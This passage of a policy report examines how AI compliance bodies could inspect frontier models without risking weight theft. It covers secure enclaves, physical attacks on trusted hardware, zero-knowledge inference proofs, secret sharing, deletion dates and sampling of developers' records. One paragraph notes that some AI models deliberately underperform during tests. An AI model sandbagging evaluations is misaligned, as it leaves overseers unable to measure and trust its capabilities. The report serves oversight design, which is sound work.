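The enclave has no permanent storage, so the weights and questions disappear when it shuts down. A thief who later broke into the auditor's office would still find the questions and the results, but nothing that belonged to the developer. A limit on outgoing data also works much better here than for inspection reports. A three-digit score can carry only about ten bits, so an auditor who hid code in the test to steal the weights could extract almost none of them.

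Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They compared it with the same model running on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
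| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is lower because it compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again. 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU.

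Most of the extra cost comes from running on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. But they noted in 2025 that this protection didn't yet work across several GPUs, and a frontier model needs many GPUs.

The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed copy, which probably explains part of the drop in correct answers. Their system can certify that the copy came from the original, but it can't guarantee that a dangerous behaviour survives compression. If the test missed a behaviour for this reason, the original would wrongly pass.

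The inspector also can't read the transcripts. A score of 2.4% doesn't show which replies were toxic or how bad they were. Some models deliberately underperform during tests, and an inspector who suspected this would want to read the answers and try other tests. The enclave therefore suits a fixed, agreed test and is much less useful for an investigation.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a few months after their paper, academic researchers showed how cheaply such an attacker could bypass that protection on Intel and AMD chips.

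The Battering RAM attack used a $50 circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. The TEE.fail attack worked on the newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. Both exploited a shortcut in the encryption, which always scrambles the same data at the same memory address in the same way. An attacker with access to the memory connection can therefore recognise repeated data or feed old data back in.

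TEE.fail also extracted the secret keys that sign the hardware's statements. Anyone with such a key can forge a statement that a test ran in an enclave when it ran on an ordinary computer or never ran at all, which could be worse for a compliance body than a leak. TEE.fail showed that this could undermine Nvidia's protected GPUs too.

Intel and AMD responded that they don't design these products to stop such physical attacks. Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 chip also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

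A remote hacker can't install a circuit board in a server, so the important question is who can enter the server room. If the developer hosts the machine, the company that most wants a pass can tamper with it. If the compliance body hosts it, a bribed technician could steal the model's weights, which the body would otherwise never have held. A sealed cabinet in a third party's data centre, with cameras that both sides can watch, seems better than either.

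Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which the October attacks didn't target, but a Chinese developer might not want to send its weights to an American company's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on several makers' systems, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. To fool a particular rival, a forger would then have to break the system that rival trusts, but a thief could steal the weights by breaking any one of the systems, since they would all hold a copy.

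### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Mathematics can replace some of this trust in hardware. The simplest tool is a commitment, in which the developer uses a hash function to turn a file into a short fingerprint and gives the body only the fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file would produce a completely different fingerprint, so the developer can't swap in another version later. The fingerprint of a terabyte of weights can be 32 bytes long, so a thief who stole it couldn't recover the weights.

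A short secret, such as a launch date, needs more protection than a fingerprint alone, because a spy who stole the fingerprint could calculate the fingerprint of every day in the next year and see which one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint, and keeps that number secret until someone needs to check the file.

A commitment shows only that a file hasn't changed, but a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about the file is true without revealing the file. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* described a system in which a developer commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a particular reply.

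Until recently, such proofs were far too slow to be practical for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, reported that the best of them were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, takes about 72 times as much GPU time as normal, or about 94 times under the heaviest load tested, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The improvement is clearly large, but it is hard to state exactly because the baselines differ.

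The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The developer commits to the weights once per model, which takes about 39 minutes. After that, a single H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds.

By these figures, a real inspection would be practical. If the body asked 10,000 questions, each using 1,024 tokens, one GPU would need about 26 hours to produce the proofs. The proofs would take up about 188 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about two days.

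The most immediate use is to show that a developer hasn't changed its model since the inspection. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, describes this as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A body that tested a model in spring could confirm in autumn that customers were still getting the same one, without ever holding the weights.

A thief at the body would find the questions, replies, proofs and commitment. The proofs should reveal nothing about the weights. The team proved this property for the protocol with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but this doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the protocol exactly. The part that creates the proofs hasn't been formally checked this way. Because that part handles the weights, a mistake there is probably the most likely cause of a leak.

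A proof about a reply also doesn't show whether the model is safe, how the developer trained it, or whether the developer has a second, better model in another building. Rivals who have promised to hold back a training run care mostly that no such run is happening, which FlashProve can't prove.

### Splitting the key

The body will still need to keep some files, at least for a while. It can encrypt them and divide the key among several holders, so that no single holder can read them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

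Real systems use enormous numbers, but the method also works with small ones if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Let the secret key be 11. The body picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 11 + 4*x*. Each of three holders gets one value:

- *f*(1) = 15
- *f*(2) = 19, which leaves 2
- *f*(3) = 23, which leaves 6

The key is the value of the line at *x* = 0. The first two holders can find it by calculating 2 × 15 − 2 = 28 and subtracting 17, which gives 11. The second and third calculate 3 × 2 − 2 × 6 = −6 and add 17, which also gives 11. A thief who has only the first share, 15, learns nothing about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys has a line that passes through that share.

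The three holders could be the body, the developer and an independent custodian in another country. Normally, the body and the developer would open files together. If the developer refused, the custodian could take its place, so the developer couldn't block an inspection by withholding its share.

If each of the three holders has a 10% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares is 2.8%. As with separate auditors, a flaw in software that all three use would make that chance much higher.

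A thief could steal one share this year and another the next. The holders can prevent this by changing their shares without changing the key. In the example, they add the line 5*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0. The new shares are 3, 12 and 4, and the first two still give 2 × 3 − 12 = −6, or 11. But combining the old first share, 15, with the new second share, 12, gives 18, which leaves 1, the wrong key. The holders have to destroy the old shares for this to work.

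Files are most vulnerable when an inspector reads them, because the text has to be readable on screen and an intruder in that computer can read it too. Giving each file its own key would limit the loss to whatever was open at the time. But inspectors would have to ask a second key holder for permission every time they opened a file, which would tempt them to keep their own copies.

### Separate bodies

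The developers could divide the work among several bodies instead of dividing a key. Each developer could have its own body, as in the earlier comparison with a shared one. Or the work could be split by subject, with one body checking computing power, another checking security, and a third testing models. Anthropic already does a little of this by working with several evaluators, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

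Most of the body's material could be divided by subject, because a thief who wants to copy a developer's methods needs many kinds of information about one company. Files on weaknesses are safer divided by developer, because an attacker gains most from a list that covers every company.

Dividing the work by subject makes some cheating harder to notice. The body that checks computing power might see a large training run, while the body that tests models doesn't know it should have received a new model. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", by which they mean judging a whole company from one part of it. Someone would have to combine the findings, perhaps a small office that receives only short answers, such as how many large runs took place and how many models went for testing. If the numbers don't match, the office can send the inspectors back.

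### Deletion dates

Strict deletion dates reduce what a thief can find without dividing anything. CISA was still holding chemical plants' security plans six months after its authority to collect them had lapsed, so the dates should take effect automatically instead of waiting for someone to decide that the files are no longer useful. One possible schedule would be:

| Material | When to delete it | What to keep |
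|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' working notes | When the verdict is final | Nothing |
| Descriptions of weaknesses | When the developer has fixed them | How serious they were and when they were fixed |
| Test answers and company records | When the time for appeals has passed | Fingerprints, scores and the test code |
| Signed verdicts | Never | The full verdict |

Deletion helps most against a short break-in. Suppose the body receives the same amount of material every month. If it keeps everything for five years, a thief who gets in for a day can take 60 months' worth, but if it deletes material after three months, the thief can take only three months' worth. An intruder who stays for 21 months, as one did at the OCC, also reads everything that arrives in that time, and so would get 81 months' worth under the five-year rule and 24 under the three-month rule. The shorter rule is still worthwhile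 in that case, but it reduces the loss by about 70%, compared with 95% for the one-day break-in.

Deleted files often survive in backups. If the body encrypts each file with a separate key split among three holders, two of them can make every copy of a file unreadable by destroying their shares of its key. This is easier than finding all the copies, but it doesn't help if an inspector has saved the readable text elsewhere.

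### Appeals after the evidence has gone

One objection to deletion is that a body can't defend a verdict without evidence. A developer that failed an inspection could appeal after the deletion date, arguing that the inspectors made a mistake. Or a rival might discover three years later that a developer had been cheating, and want to know whether the inspectors missed it.

Part of the answer is to tie the deletion date to the verdict. The body would keep the evidence until the appeal period ended, and an appeal would postpone deletion. Brundage and colleagues already want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, because AI systems change so quickly. A lapsed verdict needs less defence than one that developers still rely on.

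The developer could also keep the original files, while the body kept only their fingerprints. In a later dispute, the developer would produce the files and the body would check that they matched. A developer might claim to have lost an awkward file, so the agreement should treat a missing file as evidence against the developer. Leaving the files with the developer adds little risk of theft, since it already has them and has to protect them anyway.

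A compliance body could rerun some tests instead of storing records of them. Rerunning a test requires the same model, and developers replace models often. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. The developer would therefore have to keep old weights for as long as anyone might want to repeat the test.

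None of this recovers what the inspectors saw or heard but didn't record. If a case depended on an engineer's hesitation in an interview, a fingerprint of the company's files would be little help. For a serious finding against a developer, the body should probably keep more evidence for longer and accept the extra risk of theft.

### Comparing developers without pooling their files

Separate bodies may also judge by different standards. Solaiman has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and gave the example of AI agents, which combine a model with other software. A weaker model can outperform a stronger one if it has better software. Two bodies that used different software could therefore rank two developers in the wrong order even if neither body made a mistake.

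The bodies could agree on the tests without sharing anything about the developers. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the signed result includes a fingerprint of the test code and questions. Five bodies could use those fingerprints to show that all five developers had faced the same test. This works for anything with a fixed procedure and a score, but not for judgements such as whether a company took a warning seriously enough. For those, a second body could inspect a few cases on the first body's premises and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

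Secret sharing can reveal the industry's total computing power without revealing any company's figure. Each developer splits its figure into shares among the same three holders, and each holder adds up the shares it receives. The sums are shares of the industry total, so any two holders can combine their sums to work it out. An agreement that limited the combined growth of all developers could use this method, though it wouldn't show which developer had broken the limit.

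### When the developer controls the building

On-site inspection has a more awkward problem, because the developer can decide what the inspectors find. It can move a sensitive project to another office, coach its staff or leave a document out of the folder. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei has conceded something similar about Anthropic's published reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, but that only works if they can look for things themselves.

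METR's experience gives some evidence that inside access can reveal more than a company chooses to publish. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less certain and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

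So an evaluator with inside access was willing to disagree in public, and Anthropic let it. But Anthropic had volunteered for the inspection, had handed over the private report itself, and could decline individual requests made for the study of its research speed. The episode therefore shows little about how inspection would work at a company that wants to deceive its inspectors.

A developer will find it harder to deceive inspectors if it has to commit to its records before it knows which ones they will ask for. Suppose it has to give the body fingerprints of all its training logs each month. If 20 of 1,000 logs are false and the inspectors choose 100 at random, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false log. They would still have to recognise it as false, perhaps by comparing it with electricity use or by talking to the engineer who ran the job. The inspectors should calculate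 the fingerprints on their own device, which could stay on the premises afterwards, as equipment sometimes does under the OPCW's managed access.

Sampling can't find a log that the developer never listed. To detect one, the inspectors need a figure that the developer doesn't control, such as the number of chips it has bought or the power its data centres draw. If the listed training runs account for only 70% of the computing power, the developer has to explain the rest. This check would still miss a secret run in a data centre that nobody has connected with the company. Finding one would probably take a tip from an employee or an intelligence service.
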